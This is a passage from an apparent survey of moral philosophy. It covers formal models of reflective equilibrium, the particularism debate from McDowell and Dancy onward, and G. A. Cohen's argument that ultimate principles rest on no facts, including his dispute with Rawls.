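| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.925 |

With the weights in the first row, Anna chooses Exception, because it scores 0.925 and Simple scores 0.875. Exception fits all her verdicts, so she stops. With the weights in the second row, which swaps those of account and systematicity, she chooses Simple. She then reverses her verdict on Dev, because this raises the total from 0.925 to 0.95. She starts with the same verdicts and the same two theories in both rows, but ends up with different principles and a different view of what Dev should do.

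The other results are less expected. In the first row, combining Simple with the reversed verdict scores higher than the combination Anna settles on, but she never reaches it because she changes only one side at a time and the step in between would lower her score. In the third row, she adopts Simple but keeps the verdict that contradicts it, because by abandoning the verdict she would lose more in faithfulness than she would gain in account. Her score is the highest available, but her theory and commitments are inconsistent. So only the second row ends in a reflective equilibrium as defined in the model.

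The method does not fix the weights, so a philosopher who rejects a theory over a case like Dev's and a colleague who keeps the theory and changes the verdict may disagree only about how much weight to give simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights yield the same best combinations, every mixture of those sets does too, which helps an investigator check how far a result depends on the weights. The result also depends on how one counts principles. If the pool included a single sentence that combined both parts of Exception, Anna's second theory would score 1 on every measure and win whatever the weights.

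The model also makes Kelly and McGrath's objection easy to see, because its score has no term for truth. Someone who starts out committed to random killing, and finds one principle that implies exactly those commitments, gets the maximum score immediately, and faithfulness then counts against changing. Setting the weight of faithfulness to zero would remove that obstacle, but under my simplified scoring or any similar one, a neat theory with matching commitments would still do as well as any other.

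In their first computer runs, Beisbart and colleagues used a topic of seven sentences and their negations, and gave the simulated person four different sets of starting commitments. The process behaved much as philosophers describe it and could improve the person's commitments, in the model's sense of improvement. These runs concern one person at a time, whereas Rawls in 1951 hoped that free discussion would gradually bring competent judges together, and O'Neil's reply to Singer needs them to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community. Every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and the model placed numerous constraints on how members deliberated, yet the community was surprisingly hard to bring to a small number of equilibria. If real communities are similar, competent people who have followed the method correctly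 may still hold conflicting principles, and each will have considered judgements that count against the others' principles.

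## The claim that no principles capture good judgement: particularism since 1979

Anyone who tries to bring verdicts and principles into equilibrium assumes that some set of principles could fit good verdicts. McDowell (1979) denied this in *Virtue and Reason*. He argued that nobody can codify a good person's outlook in rules from which someone without that person's sensitivity could work out the same verdicts. If he is right, Rawls's search for an explication of considered judgements will always fail somewhere, however competent the judges.

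A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge. He denies that the knowledge consists of general rules and an ability to spot the cases they cover, a view he thinks seems plausible only to people who already assume it. However carefully someone drew up a code of kindness, he argues, a case would eventually turn up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong, and they need not have changed their mind about kindness. *Neither Generalism nor Particularism* quotes his alternative, that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person".

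### The pupil who adds 2

One objection to particularism is that without a rule, nothing makes a person's verdicts consistent. If Anna calls one refusal unkind and another not, but can't give a rule that separates them, how does she differ from someone who uses the word at random?

McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000". The teacher can explain that he must take the same step each time, but the pupil may understand "the same step" differently. Explanations come to an end somewhere, and then the teacher has to rely on the pupil finding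 the usual continuation natural.

McDowell takes the example to show that even in arithmetic a formula does not guarantee consistency by itself. People who add 2 go on in the same way because they share reactions to their training, and the same may be true of people who recognise kindness. If so, their inability to produce a formula does not prove that they are using the word at random.

This defends McDowell's claim against an objection, but it is not evidence that the claim is true. "Add 2" is a complete and accurate code for the series even if a pupil misunderstands it. The example shows that having a rule is not enough to apply it correctly, which could be true even if there were a complete set of moral rules. Kant, a leading defender of principles, accepted this. *Neither Generalism nor Particularism* points out that he thought people need judgement to apply a rule, and that any further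 rule for applying it would also need judgement, without end. He thought the duty not to commit suicide was absolute, but he left it to judgement whether someone who leaps to certain death to save his country commits suicide. Evidence that morality cannot be codified has to include cases in which codes go wrong, and some reason to think there will always be more such cases.

### Reasons that change sides

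Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, offered such a reason in books published in 1993 and 2004. He defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against, in another. That people will enjoy an event is normally a reason to hold it, but Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, reports Dancy's comment that the pleasure people get from watching a hanging makes it morally worse. On this view, the crowd's enjoyment counts against the hanging, rather than being a reason for it that other reasons outweigh. Dancy therefore goes further than Ross, whose prima facie duties always count in the same direction even when something outweighs them.

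Dancy's encyclopedia entry *Moral Particularism* argues that reasons of every kind are holistic, meaning that the same feature can count differently in different cases. If something looks red to Anna, she normally has a reason to believe it is red. But if she believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance gives her a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons obeyed a stricter logic than other reasons, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral. He concluded that an ethics of principles is inconsistent with holism, because a principle such as "lying is wrong" implies that a feature counts the same way wherever it occurs.

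Hooker denies that any consideration in these examples counts for something in one case and against it in another. In his view, Anna's full reason was that the thing looked red and she believed that conditions were normal, and this combination always supports the same conclusion. Similarly, *non-sadistic* pleasure might always count in favour of an event and sadistic pleasure always against.

In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity shows how little may separate the two sides. They can agree about when a person has a reason and disagree only about how much to include in the description of it. Väyrynen adds that examples cannot settle the matter, because each side reads into them its own view of what the reason is. The dispute doesn't affect a test of a theory against the hanging, since both descriptions lead to the same verdict. It matters more whether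 anyone can list the conditions under which enjoyment, or a promise, counts.

### Writing the conditions into the principle

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), reply to Dancy that a principle can include those conditions. For promises, a principle of this kind might read:

> A promise to do something always counts in favour of doing it, provided that nobody deceived or coerced the promiser into making it, the act is itself morally permissible, and the recipient has not cancelled the promise.

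Anna's promise to return the book meets these conditions, so it gives her a reason to return it. Dev's promise of a bicycle does not meet them, because his friend lied to get the promise, so Dev has no reason from it to hand over the bicycle. Whether a promise gives a reason therefore varies from case to case, as holists claim, even though the principle has no exceptions.

Richard Holton makes the same point with a compost heap. Adding alkaline material helps the worms if the heap is too acidic and harms them if it is already alkaline, so its effect depends on the rest of the heap. Yet a gardener can work out the conditions in which worms thrive and write a short set of rules about both the material and the heap. So holism alone gives no reason to think moral principles are impossible. A particularist also needs to show that the relevant conditions are endless.

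Some particularists respond that principles are possible but would be a "cosmic accident", because nothing about reasons requires them to behave in ways that principles can capture. McKeever and Ridge argue for principles from a premise particularists accept, that people often know what is right in a particular case. To know that her promise counts, they argue, Anna must be sensitive to the absence of anything that would cancel it. No finite person could be sensitive to the absence of infinitely many things, so the list of things that could cancel it must be finite. Väyrynen observes that they still have to explain why the limits of human knowledge should limit how complicated morality is. It is also doubtful that sensitivity requires a list, since a driver can see that the road ahead is clear without having a finite list of the things that might block it.

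The principle about promises has a different weakness, because one of its conditions is itself moral. To apply it, a person must already be able to tell which acts are impermissible, and particularists suspect that words like "impermissible" cover a variety of acts that no non-moral description could capture. Hooker replies that people can accept this without being particularists. His example is G. E. Moore, who held a general principle about producing good but thought that nobody could define "good". Hooker is right that such people need not be particularists, but a person with no independent grasp of what is permissible still could not use such a principle to check anyone's verdicts.

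### "That's it", and principles with hedges

Perhaps the exceptions really do go on for ever. Killing is wrong, but not in self-defence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that the exception has its own exception when the defender overreacts. Holton allows that for any principle someone can imagine a further fact that would reverse the verdict. He still thinks that principles can justify verdicts, because an imagined fact is no objection if it does not actually obtain. What an argument needs is a statement that nothing else is relevant, which he calls "That's it":

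1. This act is a killing.
2. If an act is a killing, and that's it, one should not do it.
3. That's it.
4. So one should not do this.

More exactly, "That's it" means that nothing *supersedes* the argument. A second principle, together with true facts, supersedes the first if it applies to a narrower class of cases and gives an incompatible verdict. If the killing was in self-defence, line 3 is false and the argument fails, but line 2 can still be true. Holton holds that every true verdict follows in this way from some true principle, but that no finite set of principles yields all the true verdicts. He calls this position *principled particularism* and compares it to arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths without also yielding falsehoods.

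Holton himself discusses a technical problem with the clause. The principle that if an act is a killing, and that's it, one *should* do it is false, but refuting it requires a case in which nothing supersedes it. Adding the words "and grass is green" to the true principle against killing produces a narrower principle that is also true and is incompatible with the false one. This narrower principle supersedes the false one in every case, so no case can refute the false one. Holton answers that a principle with idle clauses added is not a genuine moral principle, though he admits that the details need work. He also points out that utilitarians need a similar clause, because they cannot infer what to do from a list of the pleasures and pains that each act would cause without adding that the list is complete.

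Principles of this kind are hard to refute even without the trick about grass. A permissible killing counts against line 2 only if nothing else about the killing was relevant, and deciding whether anything else was relevant takes moral judgement. Holton accepts that nobody can be certain that "That's it" is true, and he expects principles to be more useful for justifying verdicts than for discovering them.

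Väyrynen allows for exceptions in another way, with *hedged* principles. Biologists and psychologists have laws with exceptions, and he thinks that moral principles can have them too if the hedge has real content. "Breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" would be empty if it meant only that breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't. Väyrynen looks for the content in the explanation of why a feature matters when it does. Suppose that inequality of well-being is bad when, and because, it is unfair. Then inequality that results from people's own choices is not bad, because it is not unfair. The same fact explains both the principle and its exceptions, so a person who understands why inequality matters can recognise an exception without a list of them.

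This seems better than an open-ended list, because it gives a reason for the exceptions. But a particularist will ask whether unfairness always counts against an arrangement. If it does, the hedged principle depends on another principle that has no exceptions. If it doesn't, defenders of the hedged principle have to explain when unfairness counts and why.

### How anyone learns the word "right"

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right acts must share a pattern, whether or not anyone has found a formula for it. They begin with how new information changes verdicts. A person hears that someone broke a promise and judges the act wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right, but returns to the original verdict after learning that it also led to many more deaths.

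The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps of their argument. Particularists normally accept *supervenience*, the claim that there can be no moral difference without some natural difference. In principle, then, there is a list, possibly infinite, of every way for an act to be right, described in full without moral words. If the entries had nothing in common except that the acts are right, someone who had met any finite number of them would have no basis for judging the next. But people do learn the word "right" from finitely many cases and apply it competently to new ones. So the entries must have something in common that a finite person can recognise, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count a true statement that connects it with rightness as a moral principle.

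Dancy replies that people can learn a word from typical examples, as the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s. They learn "bird" from creatures that fly and have wings and feathers, and later accept a penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical features. Right acts might likewise resemble one another in overlapping ways, with no single feature common to all of them. Dancy's entry makes a similar comparison with "and", which a competent speaker understands in "two and two make four" and in "the smoke rose higher and higher" without relying on a core meaning.

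Dancy's examples count against a single shared feature, but it is less clear that they count against a pattern, because having enough of the typical features is itself a pattern, though an untidy one. If a child can detect it, then something finite separates right acts from wrong ones, which is most of what the learning argument was meant to establish.

But a pattern can exist even if no one can state it. People can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Likewise, everyone who has learned the word "right" could be following a pattern in right acts that is too complicated for anyone to put into a principle. Väyrynen notes that a finite list of conditions might be too long for a human to think. Cullity similarly takes McDowell's argument to rely only on the fact that people lack non-moral concepts that pick out exactly the kind acts or the right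 acts, and he sees no good argument that there *could* not be such concepts.

McDowell and his opponents could therefore both be right. People's verdicts might follow a pattern even if every code they managed to write went wrong somewhere. But nobody could then use the pattern as an independent check on those verdicts, because nobody could state it.

The pupil in Wittgenstein's example is also a problem for the learning argument. He found a pattern in the numbers, but not the one his teacher had in mind. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, so the existence of a pattern does not explain how people learn the same one. They must also find the same things similar. Two groups with different upbringings might learn "right" from the same hundred cases and disagree about the next one, and the hundred cases would not settle which group had applied the word correctly.

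### Whom to trust with a promise

Even if sensitive people can do without principles, others may need to know how such people will act. Hooker imagines a farmer who needs help with next month's harvest to avoid bankruptcy. Two strangers, Patty and Gerry, each offer that help in return for the farmer's help this week, but the farmer can make a deal with only one of them. No court will enforce the deal and neither stranger is worried about reputation, so the farmer must choose on the basis of their moral outlooks alone. Gerry believes that a promise always counts unless it was obtained by coercion or deception or is a promise to do something immoral. He would break his word to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. Patty, a sincere particularist, thinks that any fact might, in some circumstances, stop her promise from counting.

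Hooker says that the farmer should choose Gerry, and that the point extends to lying, theft and violence. He argues that if two moral outlooks are otherwise equally plausible, the one that lets strangers trust each other is preferable. He does not treat trustworthiness as proof that an outlook is true, because someone who thought that breaking a promise could never be right would be even more reliable than Gerry, and Hooker thinks that view is false. His argument therefore supports having principles as guides much more strongly than it supports the claim that principles make acts right or wrong.

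The example also depends on the farmer knowing nothing about Patty except her theory. Hooker says that some of his best friends consider themselves particularists and that he would trust their promises, though he suspects that they do not really live by their particularism. Particularists can also say, as Dancy does, that some features are *default* reasons, which count unless something prevents them from counting. If promises are among them, Patty is less erratic than she sounds. But the farmer will still want to know what might prevent a promise from counting, which amounts to asking Patty for at least part of a principle.

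### Principles for particularists

Dancy still saw a use for principles. In 1993 he described a moral principle as a reminder of the sort of importance a feature can have in suitable circumstances. Rebecca Stangl objected in 2006 that one suitable case would then be enough to establish a principle, and no case could refute it. If folding one's hands three times in an hour could be an act of bravery in some strange situation, "folding one's hands three times in an hour is good" would have the same standing as "bravery is good".

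In *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, Kuusela answers Stangl by distinguishing between formulating a principle and finding out whether it is true. A person can formulate a principle from a single case, real or imagined, by picking out one of its features and dropping all reference to the case itself. That case is not enough to show that the principle is true. Kuusela holds that a principle is true in so far as verdicts that accord with it would generally be true. For example, anyone can formulate the principle that acts done on a Tuesday are wrong, and invent a case to fit it, but most of the verdicts that accord with it would be false.

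Kuusela thinks that a variety of examples helps people to understand why lying is wrong when it is wrong, for instance because a lie misleads people about their options and so interferes with how they set and pursue their own goals. People don't need to count cases, because one clear example of bullying can be enough to change someone's mind about bullying in general if it reveals what bullying amounts to. But Kuusela doubts that anyone could specify in advance every situation in which a principle holds. He is not sure that "murder is wrong" would apply if an evil scientist had created a murderous double of him and he killed it.

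This account is more useful than Dancy's for testing principles, since it allows cases to refute them. Kuusela leaves it vague how many false verdicts a true principle can give. He also makes the truth of "lying is wrong" depend on the cases in which lying is wrong, so the principle can hardly be what makes those lies wrong. The remark about people's goals explains that instead, but it is itself general, and a generalist may say that it was the real principle all along. Kuusela answers that this explanation has exceptions too, because people need not respect immoral goals.

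The two sides have moved closer on some points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (last revised in 2023), they generally agree that the enormous list that supervenience guarantees is not a moral principle, because it includes irrelevant details and explains nothing. Väyrynen reports that some particularists no longer deny that there are true principles, and claim only that morality does not depend on any. Philosophers still dispute whether a principle can have endless exceptions, and whether principles help to make acts wrong or, as Selim Berker holds, merely refer to the features that do.

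Väyrynen warns that if holism is true, philosophers might be unable to generalise widely from imaginary cases such as the trolley problems, in which a person must decide whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or cause it to kill one. An imaginary case is helpful because it is simpler than a real one, but a person must already understand what matters in the real case to know that the imaginary one leaves out nothing important. According to Kuusela, Dancy answers that an imaginary case shows the importance that a feature *can* have. On that view, Ross's example of two men dying alone shows that a promise can matter even when keeping it does nothing for anyone's confidence in promises. The example can inform, but not settle, the further judgement of whether Anna's promise matters on a wet Friday.

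## Cohen's argument that ultimate principles rest on no facts (2003–2008)

Particularists dispute whether moral judgement needs principles at all. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, assumed that people hold principles and asked what those principles rest on. In *Facts and principles*, Cohen (2003) argued that a fact supports a principle only because of some further principle, and that this series ends with a principle that rests on no facts. Most people would cite facts to defend their principles. They might say that people should keep their promises because nobody could plan anything otherwise, or that doctors should earn more than porters because too few people would train as doctors on a porter's wage. On Cohen's argument, such answers are incomplete because they leave out the further principle.

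Cohen revised the article as *The Facts*, a chapter of his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Kofman (2012), who argued with Cohen about the thesis for years, reports in *How Insensitive* that Cohen hoped it would be his most enduring contribution to philosophy.

### The three premises

Cohen defines a *principle* as "a general directive that tells agents what (they ought, or ought not) to do". A *fact* is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Examples include laws of physics, findings in psychology and the history of a country's tax system. A principle is *fact-sensitive* if facts are at least part of a person's grounds for holding it, and *fact-free* (Cohen usually writes "fact-insensitive") if they are not.

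The thesis is conditional. If any facts support any principles, then some fact-free principle explains why they do. Cohen argues for it from three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, to which a person could stay committed while denying the fact.
3. The series of more and more ultimate principles comes to an end.

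Cohen thinks it self-evident that something always explains why a ground supports what it supports. Someone who claimed that the price of fish is a reason to keep promises would have to explain why. So would someone who gave as a reason that people's plans depend on promises, although hardly anyone would ask them to.

Cohen offers no proof that the explanation must include a further principle, but challenges anyone who doubts it to find a fact that supports a principle, together with a credible explanation that invokes no other principle. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, defends Cohen but considers this challenge rather weak support for his claim. He prefers the political philosopher David Miller's suggestion that the further principle makes the argument valid. The fact that a selfish character makes it impossible to maximise utility does not by itself imply that selfish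 people should try to change. The inference is valid if one adds the principle that people should maximise utility.

Miller's version is easier to defend, but Cohen had declined to rest his case on logic. In a passage that Bertram (2003) quotes in *Cohen on facts and principles*, Cohen writes that he is asking what makes a ground a justification, and that his claim about further principles is not "a move demanded by logic". This matters because a premise can make an argument valid without explaining anything. The premise "If a selfish character makes it impossible to maximise utility, selfish people should try to change" would also make the inference valid, but it would not explain why utility matters.

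Cohen has several reasons for thinking that the series ends. He finds it implausible that anyone could keep answering "why?" with credible principles for ever, and he expects few people to believe that there are infinitely many relevant principles. He also says that a person who had to go on for ever would not know why she holds the principles she does, and he restricts his thesis to people who do know. According to Kofman, Cohen thought a few steps, "say five", would be enough in any actual case.

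It follows that every fact-sensitive principle depends on a fact-free one. If Cohen is right, all ultimate principles are fact-free. But as Johannsen points out in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, a fact-free principle need not be ultimate, because another fact-free principle might support it.

### Promises, one step at a time

Cohen's main example is about promises. Ronzoni and Valentini set it out in full in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. The example applies directly to Anna and her borrowed book.

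Anna believes that people should keep their promises. Asked why, she cites a fact: only if people keep their promises can those who rely on them pursue their projects. For example, a friend may need a book that Anna promised to return in order to prepare a class. Asked why that fact supports the principle, Anna answers that people should help others to pursue their projects. This second principle does not depend on the fact she cited. If people always had good back-up plans, so that broken promises never held anyone up, Anna would lose her reason for keeping promises. But she could still think that people should help others with their projects, though they would have to do it in other ways.

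Anna's second principle may rest on a different fact, that people can be happy only if they are able to pursue their projects. That fact supports the principle only if people's happiness should be promoted, which is a third principle. If psychologists found that people without projects are just as happy, Anna would lose her reason for helping with projects, and therefore her reason for keeping promises. She could still believe in promoting happiness. If she has no factual reason for that belief, the series of principles is complete. If she does have one, she can be asked again why that fact supports her belief.

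| If Anna stops believing that | she loses her reason to | but can still believe that people should |
|---|---|---|
| people can pursue their projects only if others keep their promises to them | keep promises | help others to pursue their projects, and promote happiness |
| people can be happy only if they can pursue their projects | help others to pursue their projects, and so keep promises | promote happiness |

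Kofman continues the series differently after the second principle. A person might want to help people with their projects because doing so shows respect for rational beings who can form plans for their lives. The principle behind this fact is that people should respect such beings. So Anna and Ben could agree about the book, promises in general and projects, and still hold different ultimate principles. Learning that projects make people miserable would undermine Anna's support for other people's projects but not Ben's.

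Someone else might reach a fact-free principle much sooner. Ross, for example, thought it self-evident that a promise counts in favour of keeping it, so for him that principle is already fact-free. You can't tell from a principle's wording whether it is fact-sensitive, because that depends on why a particular person holds it.

Cohen's analysis also applies to everyday instructions. A person turns off the lights when leaving a room because she believes that lighting an empty room wastes electricity and that waste is wrong. If the first belief turned out to be false, she could leave the lights on without changing her mind about waste.

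### What Cohen leaves open

Cohen believed that there are true moral principles, but his argument does not depend on that belief. He meant the argument to be neutral in what he mockingly called the "realism/anti-realism/quasi-realism" controversy. A realist can take an ultimate principle to be a truth that holds whatever the facts are, and an expressivist might take it to be an attitude that a person would keep whatever the facts turned out to be.

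Bertram stresses that Cohen's claim concerns the logical structure of Anna's beliefs once she has them, not how she came by them. She may have learned about promises from being let down, and she may have needed years of experience to see why projects matter to people. The claim also doesn't guarantee that her beliefs are any good. Johannsen takes an example from the philosopher Robert Jubb, in which someone thinks that everyone under six feet tall should be killed because all such people are evil. His ultimate principle, that everyone who is evil should be killed, explains why he holds the principle about height, but it gives nobody a good reason to accept either.

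Facts also matter because they determine what a principle requires in a given case. Nobody can apply "help others to pursue their projects" to Anna without knowing whether her friend needs the book. A fact-free principle may even mention facts. Pogge, a philosopher in the Rawlsian tradition, distinguishes the facts a principle mentions from the facts that must hold for it to apply at all. One example is the principle that if there are beings who can plan their lives, they should treat one another as equals. It mentions a fact about such beings, but a person could hold it without believing that any exist. Pogge expects Cohen would accept ultimate principles of this kind.

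### Who has a clear grasp?

Cohen says that his thesis holds for anyone's principles, correct or not, provided that the person clearly grasps what her principles are and why she holds them. Few people could explain all their principles on demand, so how widely the thesis applies depends on how strictly one reads this condition.

Johannsen reads the condition generously. He takes Cohen to be interested in what explains a person's belief, and he counts reasons she has never put into words, as long as a questioner could draw them out. On this reading, the condition excludes only people who have no reasons for a principle and people whose reasons never end.

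This keeps most people within the argument's scope, but it gives the questioner a good deal of influence. Suppose Anna learned as a child to keep promises and never wondered why. When someone presses her to say why, she mentions other people's projects. She may be reporting what she believed all along, or she may be producing a respectable reason on the spot. In the second case, the new principle explains her answer to the questioner but not her belief about promises, which comes from her upbringing.

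The condition also fits badly with two kinds of people who seem to understand their own convictions well. The first is McDowell's kind person, who reliably sees what kindness requires but has no rule from which her verdicts follow. Bertram therefore thinks the thesis is of limited interest to particularists. The second is someone who holds several principles because each fits with the others and with her verdicts on cases. She may know exactly why she holds each one, yet her reasons do not lead to a single ultimate principle. Cohen could answer that she has described her evidence for the principles but still has to say what would make them true.

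Bertram notes that Cohen applied his conclusion to "the structure of the objective truth about principles" as well as to the beliefs of particular people. The clear-grasp condition can rule out an endless series of principles in someone's beliefs, but not among moral truths, if there are any, because nobody needs to have grasped those. For those truths, Cohen has to rely on the claim that an infinite number of principles is implausible.

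### The quarrel with Rawls

Cohen's main target was Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* derives principles of justice from an imagined choice. In the *original position*, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, which Rawls thought they needed in order to choose. In a passage that Ronzoni and Valentini quote, he says that "one cannot avoid assumptions about general facts". He also wrote that only the conditions of "our life as we know it" can justify a conception of justice.

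Kofman traces Cohen's thesis to an earlier argument over Rawls's *difference principle*, one of the principles chosen in the original position. The principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Many egalitarians worried that it would permit very large inequalities if talented people refused to use their talents without very high pay. Rawls replied that inequalities will not usually be excessive where markets are competitive and people can move between classes.

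Cohen argues from this reply that Rawls must also hold that large inequalities are objectionable in themselves, whatever economists find out about incentives. If the difference principle were the only principle governing inequality, no inequality that helped the worst-off people could be excessive, and Rawls would have had no reason to reassure anyone. Rawls had made a similar complaint about utilitarians. They can say that slavery never in fact produces the most happiness, but then their opposition to slavery depends on a calculation. Kofman accepts that Rawls relies on a principle of equality, and adds that this principle could itself rest on other facts, such as people's capacity to plan their lives. Cohen would look for another principle that explains why those facts matter.

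Mandle (2003), in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, agrees with Cohen about the principle of equality but says that Rawls states it openly. He thinks Cohen misread the phrase "first principles". Rawls meant first principles *of justice*, which other kinds of moral principle might still support, and he never said whether those other principles would depend on facts. Rawls's remark about "our life as we know it" was aimed at principles that work only if the public is deceived, and at appeals to an afterlife in which God puts injustices right. If Mandle is right, Cohen was wrong to treat Rawls as an opponent, but his thesis is unaffected. Mandle says he does not necessarily disagree with it.

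Cohen's second objection concerns the original position itself. Choosing principles in that way needs a justification, and Rawls's is that people are free and equal. Cohen takes this to be a moral principle that the procedure presupposes and so cannot produce. He noticed one possible reply, that the principle behind the procedure might be *methodological*, meaning that it guides people in choosing principles without directly telling them how to act.

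Ronzoni and Valentini develop this reply on behalf of constructivists. Their series ends with the principle that theorists should not start from assumptions that go beyond what they can plausibly claim to know. Nobody has compelling proof that independent moral truths exist, or that they don't. So theorists should look for principles that everyone could accept, and on this account treating people as free and equal is part of that search. Ronzoni and Valentini therefore accept that the series ends with a fact-free principle but deny that it has to be a principle of action. They admit that they have only sketched how principles of justice would follow. Their reply also leaves a gap, because a believer in hierarchy may concede that he can't prove his view and still ask why he owes other people terms they can accept. It is hard to answer him without some principle about how to treat people.

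### Rules of regulation

Cohen thought that Rawls had confused the question of what justice is with the question of which principles a society should adopt to regulate its affairs. He called the answers to the second question *rules of regulation*. A society adopts such rules, through law or social practice, for their expected effects, which depend on the facts. To decide whether those effects are good, people need principles that they did not adopt for their effects.

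Suppose that surgeons in some country will work full time only if they earn five times the average wage, and that the poorest patients would suffer most if the surgeons worked less. A rule that permits the high wage may be the best one available. On Cohen's view, this would not make the inequality just, because the surgeons' demand is selfish and the rule only accommodates it. If surgeons later became willing to work for less, the country should change the rule, without anyone having to revise their view of justice.

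Considerations that have nothing to do with justice can count in favour of a rule of regulation. *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) mentions three that Cohen recognised. A rule may make some people better off and nobody worse off, the public may be able to check easily whether people are following it, and it may keep people's support over time. Cohen allowed that the original position, or something like it, might be the right way to choose rules of regulation, though he had separate doubts about that.

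Not every fact-sensitive principle is a rule of regulation, as Mandle (2009) points out in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, part of an online discussion of Cohen's book. Anna's principle about promises is fact-sensitive, since she holds it because of what promises do for people's projects. But she regards it as a truth about how people should behave, not as a device she has adopted to get them to behave better. Someone who drafts a law of contract may be adopting rules for that purpose.

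Cohen's distinction allows him and Rawls to agree about policy. Their remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of political philosophy. Cohen thought it should settle what people ought to think about justice, even when the answer makes no practical difference. Rawls wanted principles for designing institutions, and Mandle observes that in a society with many religions, requiring people to agree on ultimate principles first might hinder that task.

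### How could anyone know a fact-free principle?

Cohen wanted philosophers to put more effort into identifying fact-free principles. He claimed that facts cannot justify these principles, but he took no position on how else anyone could justify them. He left open that ultimate principles might be self-evident, need no grounds, or not be objects of belief at all.

Mandle argues that Cohen's view leaves ultimate principles without any justification. If a fact justified an ultimate principle, then by Cohen's argument a further principle would explain why, and the first principle would not be ultimate. Nor would it be ultimate if another principle justified it. So an ultimate principle must either justify itself or go unjustified. Mandle prefers reflective equilibrium, where support can run in both directions, and he suspects that Cohen's narrow view of justification excludes it.

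The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in the comments below Mandle's post that the word "justify" had blurred the distinction between evidence and explanation. There may be no deeper explanation of why the law of gravity holds, but people still get evidence for it whenever they see a ball fall. Similarly, an ultimate moral principle need not have an explanation, but its fit with people's particular judgements can still be evidence that it is true. Hurka's example was Sidgwick, whom Rawls classed as an intuitionist even though Sidgwick argued for his principles partly from their agreement with common-sense morality.

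Mandle was not convinced by the comparison. People can ask what explains a ball's fall, but it makes no sense to ask what justifies it. They can ask for a justification of a moral principle, and he could not see what would be left to explain once they had one. Bertram suggested testimony as a counterexample, since a person can have good reason to believe something because a reliable expert said so. Mandle answered that a reliable expert must be responding to the right reasons, and that those reasons justify the belief.

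Hurka has the stronger argument in this exchange. If a wise friend tells Anna that people should keep their promises, Anna has evidence for the principle even if she has no idea what her friend's reasons are. But the friend's word does not make the principle true, just as the gods' love, in the *Euthyphro*, could be a perfect sign of holiness without making anything holy. Cohen's argument needs this distinction between evidence for a principle and what makes it true. If "support" included evidence, testimony would be a counterexample to his second premise, because the friend's word counts as evidence due to her reliability, which is a fact and not a further moral principle.

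It is less clear whether Cohen kept the explanation of a principle apart from the justification for believing it. In a note in the 2008 book, he says he need not deny that people develop a moral theory by moving back and forth between their moral judgements and more abstract principles, but he would reject "an expanded description that adds factual beliefs to the mix". Another commenter took this as a sign that Cohen had extended his claim about explanation to how people justify their beliefs. On Hurka's reading, the restriction is unnecessary, because facts could help people find a principle without being part of what makes it true. Taken strictly, the note would exclude the psychological and economic theories that Daniels added to reflective equilibrium.

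The note does allow appeal to particular judgements, although Cohen's definition of a fact as any truth other than a principle could seem to exclude them. Under that definition, the verdict that Anna ought to return the book would, if true, be a fact, yet many people think that such verdicts support principles. But the note separates moral judgements from factual beliefs, so Cohen evidently did not mean to count verdicts as facts. Judging the real Anna does require some factual beliefs, such as that she made a promise, but a person could judge an imaginary Anna without believing anything about what has actually happened. Imagined cases, which Rawls excluded in 1951, are therefore the natural evidence for a fact-free principle.

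Cohen acknowledged that it is "bewildering" to try to say which principles we would affirm for beings who are like human adults but normally live for only twenty-four hours. They could hardly promise to return a book in a few days, and it is hard to say what would count as a project for them or how much a wasted hour would matter. Mandle takes this to show that our most secure moral judgements depend on ordinary facts. He grants that we may not fully understand justice until we know what it requires for every conceivable kind of being, but he expects to learn more by studying people as they are.

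Some imagined cases, such as Ross's two men dying alone, are much less strange. Anna can similarly vary her own case by supposing that her friend has no plans for the book and would not be held up if she never returned it. If she still thinks the promise counts for something, other people's projects were never her only reason for keeping promises. She thereby learns something about her own principles that she could not learn from Cohen's argument, which shows at most that she has a fact-free principle, not which one it is.

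## Objections to Cohen: is the thesis true, and does it matter?

Cohen's critics disagree about his thesis that every principle resting on facts depends on one that doesn't. Some think his argument leads to an infinite regress. Others think the thesis is true but largely uninformative, and several accept it but deny that it undermines Rawls's theory.

### Does the questioning ever stop?

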